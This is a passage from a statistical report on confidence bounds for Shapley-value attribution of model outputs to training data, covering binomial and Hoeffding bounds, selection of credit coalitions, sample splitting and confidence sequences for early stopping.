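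In 2019 tests on artificial data, the method did poorly when one stratum was all zeros except for a very few ones, even with the true variances supplied. All-or-nothing values produce this pattern for most training examples.

### One pivotal player per order

If v is monotone and all-or-nothing, at most one player in each order turns the score from 0 to 1. That player is called *pivotal*, and player i is pivotal with probability φᵢ. The number of times player i is pivotal in M independent orders, Kᵢ, follows a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability φᵢ.

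Estimating a Shapley value is then the same problem as estimating a proportion from an opinion poll, for which exact bounds exist. The lower bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which a binomial count would be Kᵢ or more with probability δ/n, or 0 if Kᵢ is 0. As before, the union bound makes these bounds hold for all players at once.

Suppose that in 256 orders A is pivotal 171 times, B 43 times, C 42 times and D never. With δ = 0.25, the methods give these lower bounds:

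| Method | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, with nothing subtracted | 0.668 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.503 | 0.003 | −0.165 |
| One-sided Hoeffding, v monotone | 0.594 | 0.094 | −0.074 |
| Empirical Bernstein, v monotone | 0.559 | 0.075 | −0.032 |
| Exact binomial | 0.620 | 0.133 | 0 |

The exact bound helps most with very large and very small values. If one of 35,000 training examples is pivotal in all 256 orders, its exact lower bound is (δ/n)^(1/M), or 0.955. The monotone Hoeffding radius gives a lower bound of 0.848, and the radius of Li and colleagues gives 0.687. This case matters for tracing a single answer, because one source may well be responsible for nearly all of it.

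When each order has at most one pivotal player, the radius need not depend on n. The players are numbered from 1 to n, and each order is recorded as its pivotal player's number, or 0 if it has none. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in the frequency of "number k or lower" for every k at once. Each player's estimate is the difference between two such frequencies, so with probability at least 1 − δ no estimate is off by more than 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2M)). For M = 256 and δ = 0.25, this radius is 0.127, which is smaller than the monotone Hoeffding radius when there are more than 1,024 players.

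Counting can also work without monotonicity. An all-or-nothing score may then rise and fall several times within an order, but each contribution is still 1, 0 or −1, so a player's Shapley value is the probability of a 1 minus the probability of a −1. Subtracting an exact upper bound on the second probability from an exact lower bound on the first, each with failure probability δ/(2n), gives a lower bound on the value. For a player who never lowered the score in 256 orders, the upper bound on the probability of a −1 is 0.013 with four players and 0.048 with 35,000. With 35,000 players, the example that raised the score every time would get a lower bound of 0.904, still far above 0.687.

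This version would fit Li and colleagues' value function, which is all-or-nothing but not necessarily monotone. They already use exact binomial probabilities elsewhere in the paper to decide when their models should stop generating candidate answers.

### Confidence intervals for voting power

Researchers on voting games used the pivotal-player argument well before it was relevant to training data. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) build confidence intervals for the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of an all-or-nothing game. They observe that the number of pivotal appearances is binomial, but use Hoeffding's inequality to get the simple interval φ̂ᵢ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)). To cover all players at once, they replace δ with δ/n, as Li and colleagues do.

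They tested the intervals on simulated votes with 10 to 13 players, whose exact indices they could compute, and repeated the sampling 10,000 times per game. In an 11-player game where they accepted a 5% chance of missing an index by more than 0.025, only about 0.005% of the estimates missed by that much. In the games where they sampled fewer orders than prescribed, between three sixteenths and a quarter of the prescribed number was enough to keep failures below the accepted rate.

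The variance explains most of this slack. With 12 players, a typical index is about 1/12, which gives a variance of 0.076, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for 0.25. The savings would be smaller for a player with about half of the power, so these games don't justify using a quarter of the orders everywhere.

Bachrach and colleagues sample independent orders of the players, although an older scheme had shown lower variance. According to *Confidence intervals for the Shapley–Shubik power index in Markovian games*, that scheme rotates a random order of the other players through all its cyclic shifts and inserts the target player at every position. These orders depend on one another, which makes a confidence interval hard to derive.

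### Why not use the bell curve?

In the example with 256 orders, the usual bell-curve interval, based on the central limit theorem, gives lower bounds of 0.623 for A and 0.132 for B, almost the same as the exact ones. So with moderate values and few players, the bell-curve approximation causes little error, but it has no advantage over the exact bound.

The bell-curve approximation is riskier when many bounds have to hold at once. Bachrach and colleagues avoid it because its confidence level is only approximate, and the small errors accumulate over many players. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the bell curve can be from the true distribution, but Maleki and colleagues point out that using it requires knowing that distribution. For A, whose distribution is known, the theorem allows an error of about 0.035 in any probability after 256 orders. With 35,000 players and δ = 0.25, each player's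 share of the failure probability is only 0.000007, which is so much smaller than the allowed error that the theorem's guarantee is useless.

Bell-curve lower bounds are least reliable for players with nearly all the credit. A player with a true value of 0.99 has a 7.6% chance of being pivotal in all 256 sampled orders. The sample variance is then zero, so the lower bound is 1, which is above the true value. With four players and δ = 0.25, each player's bound may fail at most 6.25% of the time, and this outcome alone exceeds that limit.

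### What the probability covers

The probability 1 − δ is over the random choice of orders. If someone repeated the procedure many times with new random orders, all the lower bounds would hold at once in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions, for the value function as the procedure evaluates it. The guarantee assumes that the number of orders is fixed in advance, since stopping when the bounds look good requires a different kind of bound.

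The derivation treats v(S) as a fixed number, but training a model involves randomness, and testing it may too. Li and colleagues generate up to 16 candidate answers per question at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the model's choice of words more random, so the same trained model could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

If every evaluation uses fresh randomness, b remains valid because contributions from different orders are still independent and between −1 and 1, but it applies to the Shapley values of the average score. Suppose each evaluation in the four-source example is wrong 5% of the time. The average score then runs from 0.05 to 0.95, and every Shapley value shrinks by a tenth, so A's falls from 0.667 to 0.6. The noise also makes the measured score rise and fall within an order even if the average score is monotone, so the monotone radius and the simple pivotal count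 no longer apply. The version of the pivotal count with separate counts for 1 and −1 still applies.

If all evaluations share one random seed, the bounds cover the Shapley values for that seed only. A different seed could give different values, and sampling more orders wouldn't reveal this.

Sampling more orders doesn't correct a systematic error in v either. Li and colleagues use *influence functions* to approximate the effect of training on each coalition, instead of retraining the model. These functions estimate from gradients how a model's parameters would change. Jia and colleagues warn that Shapley estimates obtained this way have no provable limit on their error. If every approximate score were within η of the true one, each Shapley value would be within 2η of its true value. This doesn't help with an all-or-nothing score, because a single wrong score is off by 1. The radius b then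 bounds only the distance to the Shapley values of the approximation, which may differ from those of the retrained models by any amount.

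## How does the selection rule build a coalition, and how many samples does it need?

The lower bounds give every player a guaranteed minimum of credit. The selection rule of Li and colleagues adds up these minimums, largest first, until they reach the threshold t:

1. Fix t, δ and M, and compute each player's lower bound Lᵢ = φ̂ᵢ − b from M random orders.
2. Sort the players by Lᵢ, highest first. Start with an empty coalition and a total of zero.
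3. Take the next player on the list. If there is none, or if its Lᵢ is zero or less, report failure.
4. Otherwise add the player to the coalition and its Lᵢ to the total. If the total is at least t, return the coalition. If not, go back to line 3.

Li and colleagues define the coalition as the smallest set of top-ranked players whose bounds add up to at least the threshold, but they don't say what happens when no such set exists. The rule can report failure at the first bound that isn't positive without missing a valid coalition, because all later bounds are at least as low and can't raise the total.

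Among coalitions of a given size, the top-ranked players have the largest sum of lower bounds. So if the rule returns k players, no smaller coalition would have passed the rule's test. When all players have the same radius, sorting by lower bound is the same as sorting by estimate. The two rankings can differ with empirical Bernstein bounds, because each player's radius depends on that player's variance.

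### Why the guarantee survives the choice

The rule favours the players whose estimates are most likely to be too high. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) shows how unreliable ordinary confidence intervals can be after this kind of selection. The paper simulated 2,000 datasets of candidates with no real signal, picked the candidate that looked best in each, and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained that value in fewer than 1% of the datasets.

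Uniform bounds avoid the problem, and the proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n lower bounds hold together. Suppose they do, and the rule returns a coalition S. Then

the sum of φᵢ over S ≥ the sum of Lᵢ over S ≥ t.

When every player's bound holds, the first inequality is true for every coalition, including S, even though the rule used the data to choose S. The second inequality is the condition for returning S. The rule can therefore return a coalition with less than t of the true credit only if some bound fails, which has probability at most δ.

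This is an instance of a general inequality that *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) identifies as the basis of such methods: the chance of an error about the selected target is at most the chance of an error about at least one target. The second probability doesn't depend on how the target is selected. Someone could swap out a player by hand, for instance because its licence is unclear, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the remaining bounds add up to t.

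The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that report failure, so the error rate among the *returned* coalitions can exceed δ. If the rule passed in only 30% of runs, δ = 0.25 would allow five sixths of the returned coalitions to have less credit than t. The true error rate is usually far lower because the radius is so conservative, but Neufeld and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation. They simulated candidates of whom only one had a true mean above zero, and widened 90% intervals with the same kind of union bound. The intervals covered the selected candidate's mean 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

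Li and colleagues apply the rule twice, first to training examples and then to the reasoning steps inside the selected examples, with a separate δ of 0.25 for each stage. If each stage draws fresh orders, both sets of bounds hold at once with probability at least 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

All of this concerns credit. Determining whether a model trained only on S would produce the output requires a further assumption.

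### More orders, fewer members

Take the four sources again, with true values of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, and set t = 0.6 and δ = 0.25. Suppose for simplicity that the estimates equal the true values. The radius of Li and colleagues is then √(2 ln 32/M), or 2.63/√M, and the outcome depends only on M:

| Orders | Radius b | Total after A | Total after B | Total after C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
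| 256 | 0.165 | 0.502 | 0.504 | 0.506 | failure |
| 390 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.600 | A, B and C |
| 510 | 0.117 | 0.550 | 0.600 | | A and B |
| 1,560 | 0.067 | 0.600 | | | A |

(B and C are tied, so A and C would do equally well in the third row.)

With 256 orders, B and C each add only 0.002, since their credit of 0.167 barely exceeds the radius, and D's bound is negative. The rule first passes at about 390 orders, when 1 − 3b reaches 0.6. It needs only two members once 5/6 − 2b reaches 0.6, and only A once 2/3 − b does. More sampling gives a smaller coalition because A's own bound rises, so the rule needs fewer other members to reach 0.6. The proof requires M to be fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover sampling until the coalition is small enough.

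Real estimates scatter around the true values, so at 1,560 orders, A's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and A passes alone only about half the time. A would need about 2,600 orders to pass alone 95% of the time.

The 390-order case has no such uncertainty. D never changes the score, so A, B and C together get exactly 1 in every sample, and the rule is certain to pass. Their total has no sampling error, yet the rule still subtracts 0.4 from it. One of the three estimates can be too high only if another is too low, but the rule subtracts enough to cover all three being too high at once.

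### Every member costs one radius

This charge limits how large a coalition can be. The bounds of k players add up to the sum of their estimates minus k × b. By efficiency, the estimates of all n players add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is at most 1. If none of them is negative, no coalition's estimates can add up to more than 1 either. So a coalition of k players can pass only if 1 − kb ≥ t, that is, if

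k × b ≤ 1 − t.

Li and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows directly from their rule. Putting in their radius and solving for M gives

M ≥ 2k² ln(2n/δ)/(1 − t)².

The number of orders grows with the square of the coalition's size. With 100 players, δ = 0.25 and t = 0.5, the minimum is:

| Members k | Radius of Li and colleagues | One-sided radius, v monotone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 12 |
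| 5 | 1,337 | 300 |
| 20 | 21,391 | 4,794 |

For a coalition of 20 members, the orders in the table's first column require more than two million evaluations of v, at 100 per order. Increasing the number of players from 100 to 35,000 doesn't quite double the orders needed, but raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies every number in the table by 25.

These are minimums for the best case, in which the coalition holds all the credit. If its members' estimates add up to s, the condition becomes s − kb ≥ t, and s − t replaces 1 − t in the formula. Five members with 80% of the credit would need 3,714 orders instead of 1,337. Negative estimates raise the limit on kb slightly. If the harmful players' estimates add up to −0.1, the others add up to as much as 1.1, and kb can be as large as 1.1 − t.

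Li and colleagues set t = 0.5 when they select examples and steps, and they use 256 orders and δ = 0.25. With these settings and no negative estimates, three players can pass only if there are at most four players in total, and two can pass only if there are at most 372. With more than 372 players, the rule either returns a single player or fails.

The k² factor comes from multiplying the largest possible error by k. For permutation sampling, Jia and colleagues require a number of orders that has a factor of n instead of k², because they bound the length of the whole error vector, which is at most √n times the largest error.

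### How much of the k² comes from the radius?

Far fewer sampled orders are needed if each player's bound reflects its own variance. With a monotone all-or-nothing value, a player's typical error after M orders is at most √(φᵢ/M). If k members share all the credit equally, φᵢ is 1/k, and their errors add up to at most √(k/M) instead of a multiple of k/√M. The number of orders needed then grows roughly in proportion to k.

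For 20 members with estimates of 0.05 each, the exact binomial lower bound reaches 0.025 after about 420 orders, which is enough for t = 0.5. The one-sided radius needs 4,794 orders. In the four-source example with 256 orders, the rule of Li and colleagues fails, but the exact bound for A is 0.620, so A passes alone. Both results assume that the value is monotone.

Correcting for fewer players also narrows the radius. Zrnic and Fithian use a small part of the failure probability to rule out targets with no realistic chance of selection, and the rest for a union bound over the plausible ones. In an example with 1,000 time points, their confidence band is about 1.5 times narrower. The reduction would be modest here. If only 100 of 35,000 training examples were plausible candidates, the radius at 256 orders would fall from 0.313 to about 0.23, and the coalition's bound would still loosen by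 one radius per member.

### Bounding the total directly

The rule needs a guarantee for the coalition's total, not for each member, so it makes sense to estimate the total itself. In each order, add up the contributions of the members of S:

Y = the sum of Xᵢ over the players i in S.

The average of Y over random orders is the sum of the members' Shapley values. If v is monotone with scores from 0 to 1, the contributions in any one order are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, so Y lies between 0 and 1 no matter how many members S has. The one-sided Hoeffding radius for the total is therefore √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)), which does not depend on k or n.

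This radius is valid only if S is fixed before anyone looks at the orders. The simplest solution is to choose S from one batch of orders, then compute the bound on S's total using only a fresh batch. Neufeld and colleagues trace this kind of sample splitting back to at least 1975. They note that S can be chosen as informally as one likes, and that the guarantee holds for each possible choice separately, not just on average over choices. So the chance of wrongly passing S is at most δ even when the first batch led to a poor S.

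Suppose 20 of 100 players have a credit of 0.04 each, the other 80 share the remaining 0.2 equally, v is monotone and all-or-nothing, t = 0.5 and δ = 0.25. A first batch of 1,000 orders credits the 20 important players about 40 times each and the others two or three times each, so it nearly always identifies the right 20. With a second batch of 100 orders, the radius is 0.083, so the coalition passes if its estimated total is at least 0.583. It almost certainly passes, because its true total is 0.8 and the estimate has a typical error of 0.04. The two batches use 1,100 orders in total. If its estimates equalled the true values, the original rule would need 59,400 orders, or 13,300 with the one-sided monotone radius.

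Exact binomial bounds for each player would need about 1,050 orders, so the second batch has no real advantage here. But those bounds require an all-or-nothing value, while the bound on the total also works for graded scores. The second batch also needs fewer evaluations per order, because computing Y takes at most two per member, which is 40 here instead of 100.

Anyone who doesn't know in advance how many players to include can test several nested coalitions on the second batch, for example the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top 20. The union bound then covers 20 totals, so δ becomes δ/20. With 100 orders, this widens the radius from 0.083 to 0.148, which is still well within the example's margin.

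### What the first batch has to get right

The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the first batch works, but a bad choice of S is unlikely to pass. The task is to find the k players with the largest total credit, which Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) treat as a problem of its own in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*. They argue that samples should go to players near the boundary, because estimating precise values for players who are clearly in or out wastes effort. In their experiments, the methods that best estimated all the values were not necessarily the best at finding the top k.

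One reason is that ranking two players depends on the error in the difference between their estimated contributions. If both contributions tend to be high in the same samples, much of the noise cancels. In permutation sampling with an all-or-nothing monotone value, at most one player gets the credit in each order, which tends to increase the noise in the difference. In the four-source example, the difference between B's and C's contributions has a variance of 0.333, compared with 0.278 if the two players had separate samples. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier designed their sampling scheme to make such comparisons easier. It could supply the first batch, even though it isn't built to give confidence bounds for the second.

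### One batch for every coalition

Splitting the sample isn't the only way to protect the bound on the total. One can also apply the union bound to coalitions instead of players. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, and for monotone v the radius that covers all of their totals at once is

√((n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2M)).

The formula uses the logarithm of the number of coalitions, which is only about 69 for 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. In the example with 20 important players, a single batch of 393 orders is enough, even if the coalition is chosen freely using that data. With 35,000 players, the same formula would require about 135,000 orders. Restricting the choice beforehand to coalitions of at most 20 members cuts this to about 940.

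A similar problem arises with *bandits*, where a learner draws samples from several sources of random rewards, called arms, to find the best ones. *Disagreement-Based Combinatorial Pure Exploration* (Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2017) studies how to find the set of arms with the largest total mean. It shows that analyses based on a separate bound for each arm can require far more samples than necessary when the permitted sets have some structure, but it finds little room for improvement when any k arms are permitted. Training data are a more favourable case because the players in one order share a total of at most 1, whereas bandit arms are sampled independently and their rewards can all be high together.

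### Estimating a group's credit

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work on totals. It defines a group's credit as the sum of its members' Shapley values, the same quantity that the selection rule bounds. Treating the group as a single player instead can give a different answer. If B and C merged into one player in the four-source example, they would get 1/2 instead of 1/3, because the merged player and A would be interchangeable. Lee and colleagues prefer the sum because it doesn't change when other contributors split or merge their data. They fine-tuned an image generator on four brands' logos and divided the credit with each group as one player. When they split two brands' images into subgroups, those brands' combined shares rose although the images were the same.

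They also found that estimating the sum directly works better than adding up separate estimates, which can multiply the error by the square root of the group's size. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of evaluations needed with separate estimates therefore grows roughly with n², while their algorithm keeps it roughly proportional to n. They tested the algorithm on artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players whose exact values they knew, with 20,000 evaluations each. It had the lowest average error at every size, ahead of seven methods that add up individual estimates, including permutation sampling.

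Their guarantee doesn't apply to tracing a single answer. It assumes that adding one example to a training set of size s changes the score by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/s, but an all-or-nothing score can jump from 0 to 1 at any size. The guarantee also covers only a group fixed in advance, so a coalition chosen from the data would again need a fresh sample.

### Totals when the value isn't monotone

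The fixed radius for a total depends on monotonicity. Without it, the score can rise and fall many times within one order, and the members of S could cause all of the rises or all of the falls, so Y can lie anywhere between −k and k. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a radius proportional to k, and the number of samples needed again grows with k². A fresh batch of samples still removes the number of players from the logarithm, but with 100 players and δ = 0.25 this reduces the number of samples only by a factor of about five.

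Limiting the total drop is enough to fix this. If the drops add up to at most d in every order, the rises add up to at most 1 + d, so Y lies between −d and 1 + d. The radius is then (1 + 2d)√(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) for a coalition of any size. Sampling alone can't prove that d is small, just as it can't prove monotonicity.

A bound on the length of the whole error vector requires no such assumption. The errors of k players add up to at most √k times that length, so the number of evaluations grows with k instead of k². Li, Yu and Low prove such a bound for a simpler version of *Adalina* that doesn't adjust the scores during sampling. This version needs 4nDC² ln(2/δ)/ε² evaluations to keep the length below ε, where C is the largest absolute score and D is the constant below π² from their other guarantee.

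For a coalition of 20 out of 100 players with 80% of the credit, t = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, this comes to 1.5 million evaluations, compared with 5.9 million for the original rule. Subtracting 1/2 from every score leaves the Shapley values unchanged and halves C, reducing the number to about 375,000. The bound covers every coalition at once, so we can use the same sample to choose the coalition and guarantee its total.

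## Can sampling stop as soon as the bounds look good enough?

The selection rule stops adding players once their lower bounds sum to the threshold t. The sampler has a separate rule and stops after drawing M orders. Li and colleagues use "stopping condition" only for adding players, and they fix the number of orders at 256 in advance.

A radius derived for a fixed M isn't valid if we recompute the bounds after each order and stop the first time a coalition passes. We might want to stop early because every order requires up to n training runs.

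### What repeated checking does to the error rate

Suppose there are two sources and either is enough to produce the answer. Whichever comes first in a random ordering gets the credit, so both have a Shapley value of 1/2 and the sampled credits behave like flips of a fair coin. To test whether either source has more than half of the credit, someone computes exact binomial lower bounds with δ = 0.25, so each source's bound is allowed a failure probability of 0.125, and stops as soon as either bound exceeds 1/2. Stopping is always an error because neither source has more than half.

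Counting the possible sequences of flips gives these error rates:

| Orders | Error if they check only now | Error if they check after every order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| 11 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| 18 | 23.8% | 46.4% |

Checking the bounds once keeps the error rate within the permitted 25%, but repeated checks push it above that because the bounds fail at each new check in some runs where they had held before. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the deviation of an average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its typical size, so the error rate approaches 100% as the checks continue.

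For this reason, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, warn against sampling Shapley values until a test succeeds. The problem is also well known from online experiments in which companies compare two versions of a product and check the results as they come in.

If v is monotone, the radius of Li and colleagues is at least twice as wide as necessary, which is enough to hide the problem. Hoeffding's inequality also limits the largest deviation over a whole stretch of orders, which implies that each doubling of the number of orders adds at most δ²/(4n) to the failure probability. With four players and δ = 0.25, that is 1/256 per doubling, so one could check after every order for 64 doublings before the bound on the failure probability reaches δ. This safety margin disappears if v isn't monotone or if one switches to a tighter bound to sample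 fewer orders.

### Splitting δ over several checks

The simplest fix is to decide in advance when to check and to divide δ among the checks. With ten planned checks, each gets δ/10, and the union bound covers all of them. For 100 players and δ = 0.25, this widens the one-sided radius by only 18%.

The number of checks can also be unlimited if their shares of δ shrink fast enough. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) divides the sampling into periods that double in length and gives period j, counting from 0, the share 6/(π²(j + 1)²) of δ. These shares sum to 1. The paper stops testing configurations of a service once the resulting bounds clearly separate the best one from the rest.

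*Empirical Bernstein stopping* combines this idea with the empirical Bernstein radius. One version gives the check after order m a failure probability of δ/(m(m + 1)), which also sums to δ over all m. Take the earlier case of one player in 100 with a value of 0.001, and suppose that the estimates equal the true values. A fixed sample of about 38,000 orders would give this player a positive lower bound, but choosing that number requires already knowing roughly how small the value is. Checking after every order requires about 176,000 orders. Checking only at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, with the doubling shares above, succeeds at 64,000, so frequent checks can require more orders than they save.

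### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for each sample size separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence moves "for all sample sizes" inside the probability statement. Its intervals therefore remain valid whenever and for whatever reason someone stops sampling. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to end evaluations of game-playing agents once the interval for an agent's average payoff is narrow enough.

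The simplest construction works as follows. Let Sₘ be the sum of a player's first m contributions minus m times its true value, and let w be the width of the range of a contribution. Pick a positive number λ and define

Wₘ = exp(λSₘ − λ²w²m/8).

W starts at 1 and is never negative, and its expected value never rises from one order to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Solving for the error of the estimate, Sₘ/m, gives a radius of ln(1/δ)/(λm) + λw²/8 that holds at every m simultaneously. The best λ depends on the sample size, so one chooses a planned size M₀ and sets λ to make the radius as small as possible there. With b₀ as the one-sided Hoeffding radius for M₀ orders, the radius after m orders becomes

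bₘ = (b₀/2) × (1 + M₀/m).

At m = M₀ this equals b₀, so someone who planned to draw M₀ orders can check after every order without widening the final bound. Covering n players again requires replacing δ with δ/n.

The drawback is that bₘ never falls below b₀/2, however long the sampling continues. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, solve this by dividing the sampling into periods of geometrically growing length, tuning one such bound to each and joining them with a union bound. For n players with contributions between −1 and 1, one version of their radius is

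1.7 × √([ln ln(2m) + 0.72 ln(5.2n/δ)]/m).

For four players and δ = 0.25, the one-sided radii are:

| Orders | Valid only at this size | Tuned to 256 orders | Howard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.294 | 0.368 | 0.464 |
| 256 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.238 |
| 1,024 | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.121 |
| 16,384 | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.031 |

The tuned radius is better when the sample size is within a small factor of the planned size. For open-ended sampling, the formula of Howard and colleagues is better, though they recommend it only where simplicity is essential, since numerical versions are tighter. One numerical version stays within twice the width of an ordinary bell-curve interval while the sample size grows 100,000-fold. They also give an empirical Bernstein version that allows an unlimited number of checks.

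### Seven people share a ride

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2021) applies a confidence sequence to Shapley values. In its example, seven people travel from the same place to destinations along one street. Travelling separately would cost them 1, 10, 40, 80, 130, 175 and 200. A shared trip costs as much as the trip to its farthest destination, and the Shapley value divides that cost among the travellers.

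Waudby-Smith and Ramdas sampled passenger orders and updated an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence for each passenger. After 1,252 orders, they could identify with high confidence the passenger with the highest value. The exact values are easy to compute in this game. The passenger with the farthest destination pays 81.8 and the next one pays 56.8.

For comparison, Hoeffding intervals for a fixed sample size would separate these two at 95% confidence after about 720 orders, if the estimates equalled the true values. But choosing 720 in advance requires knowing the gap between the two.

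The seven passengers have only 5,040 possible orders. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas sampled them without repeats and had seen a quarter of them when they stopped. Avoiding repeats tightens the bounds as fewer unseen orders remain, but the advantage is negligible until the sample is larger than roughly the square root of the number of possible orders. With 20 players, that square root is already more than a billion, so avoiding repeats would not help with training data.

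### Finding the k players with the highest values

*Top-k identification* is the task of finding the k players with the highest Shapley values, and the ride example is the case where k = 1. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) study this task for loan applications. US lenders have to give reasons for a rejection, so they need to know which few input features counted most against the applicant, but not each feature's exact Shapley value.

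Kariyappa and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε: every selected feature's value must be at least the k-th highest value minus ε. They compare two conditions for ending the sampling:

- The *naive* condition is that every feature's confidence interval is at most ε wide.
- The *overlap* condition looks at only two features. Among the k features with the highest estimates, take the one with the lowest lower bound. Among the others, take the one with the highest upper bound. Sampling ends when that upper bound exceeds that lower bound by no more than ε.

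The overlap condition also shows where more samples would help, so one of their methods, SamplingSHAP@k, draws new samples only for those two features. On four credit datasets, with k = 4 and ε = 0.005, it needed 3.3 to 14.2 times fewer model evaluations than the same estimator with the naive condition. The largest reduction was on a German dataset with 61 features, from about 398,000 evaluations to 28,000. KernelSHAP estimates all features together and can't sample them selectively, so it gained only from the overlap condition, needing 1.2 to 8 times fewer evaluations.

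These savings are possible because the required precision depends on the gap between the k-th value and the next one. In the four-source example, A leads B and C by 0.5, so a radius of 0.25 is enough to show that A is first. With monotone v, δ = 0.25 and two-sided Hoeffding bounds for a fixed sample, reaching that radius takes 28 orders, while estimating all four values to within 0.05 takes 694.

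SHAP@k uses confidence intervals based on the normal distribution. They are designed for a sample size fixed in advance, but the method recomputes them every round until its stopping condition holds, so its stated failure probability isn't guaranteed. The experiments set that probability to one in a million, so the true rate could be much higher and errors would still be uncommon. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides similar intervals that allow continuous checking, though, like those in SHAP@k, they are exact only in the limit of large samples.

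Goldwasser and Hooker propose two fixes. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid after any number of samples. When StableSHAP can't yet rank two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, with a sample size calculated to be large enough to rank them. Goldwasser and Hooker tested both methods on five datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. Whenever the methods finished, the error rate was no higher than the permitted 10% or 20%. StableSHAP's error rate reached those limits in some cases. SPRT-SHAP's was usually far below them, but in nine of ten settings the method failed to establish the order of the top five features within its sampling budget.

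StableSHAP's good results are weaker evidence than they look because every retry is another chance to make a mistake, even though fresh samples make each test independent of the previous ones. A strict guarantee would also require splitting the permitted error rate across the attempts.

### Comparing players on the same coalitions

*Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling* (CMCS), a 2025 top-k method by Kolpaczki and colleagues, reduces the noise in comparisons between players. Each round draws a coalition size uniformly from 0 to n, then a random coalition S of that size. It then computes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S∖{i}) for every player i, whether or not i is already in S. This gives one marginal contribution per player from n + 1 evaluations of v, and the average of a player's contributions is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

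Because all players' contributions are measured against nearly the same coalition, they tend to be high or low together. In the four-source example, the difference between B's and C's contributions therefore has a variance of 0.167, half its variance in permutation sampling. For A and B, the variance is 0.417, compared with 0.583 in permutation sampling.

Kolpaczki and colleagues combined this sampler with the stopping condition and selective sampling of SHAP@k. They tested the combination with k = 5 on ten games whose players were 10 to 20 features. In seven of the games, v was the accuracy or fit of a model retrained on each subset of features, which is close to the training-data setting. The combination needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than SamplingSHAP@k in all ten games. CMCS without selective sampling needed 2.6 to 5.9 times as many evaluations as the combination, so selective sampling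 saved more evaluations than the change of sampler did. The combination still relies on bell-curve intervals that it checks repeatedly.

### A fixed k is not a credit threshold

Knowing the top k players doesn't reveal how much credit they have. The top player might have 2/3 of the total, as A does, or 2% of it if the rest is spread over a hundred others. The user also has to choose k in advance, whereas the threshold rule determines the size of the coalition.

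Conversely, credit can pass a threshold before the ranking is clear. B and C are tied, so sampling can never establish which belongs in the top two, and a top-k method can stop only because of the tolerance ε. The threshold rule doesn't need to break the tie, because A together with either B or C has 5/6 of the credit.

### A threshold rule that can stop early

The procedure below is this report's own combination of the threshold rule of Li and colleagues with the tuned confidence sequence. None of the works above tests it.

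```
choose t, δ, the planned size M₀ and the maximum number of orders
w  ← 1 if v is known to be monotone, otherwise 2
b₀ ← w × √( ln(n/δ) / (2M₀) )
total[i] ← 0 and best[i] ← −∞ for every player i

for m = 1, 2, 3, … up to the maximum:
    draw a fresh random order of the players
    add each player's marginal contribution to total[i]
    b ← (b₀/2) × (1 + M₀/m)
    best[i] ← the larger of best[i] and total[i]/m − b
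    sort the players by best[i], highest first
    add players while best[i] > 0, until the sum reaches t
    if the sum reaches t: return this coalition

report failure
```

With probability at least 1 − δ, every player's bound holds after every order. The procedure can therefore keep each player's highest lower bound so far, and any coalition it returns has at least t of the true credit. Checking the bounds requires no extra training runs.

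For the four sources with t = 0.6, δ = 0.25 and w = 2, and with estimates equal to the true values, these numbers of orders are enough:

| Coalition that passes | M fixed in advance | Tuned to 256 | Tuned to 1,248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 312 | 316 | 416 |
| A and B | 408 | 438 | 500 |
| A | 1,248 | never | 1,248 |

Stopping at the first success gives the largest coalition in the table. Anyone who wants a smaller one can keep sampling and take a later coalition, since the bounds hold at every m. The planned size still matters, because with M₀ = 256 the radius never becomes small enough for A to pass alone.

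Large coalitions still need many sampled orders, because the procedure subtracts one radius for every member. Bounding a large coalition's total credit on a fresh batch of orders works better, and this bound can also be a confidence sequence. The earlier example, with 20 important players out of 100, used a fresh batch of 100 orders. With M₀ = 20 and the same δ, a sequential bound on the total would pass after about ten fresh orders on average.

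## Does a coalition that passes the threshold suffice on its own?

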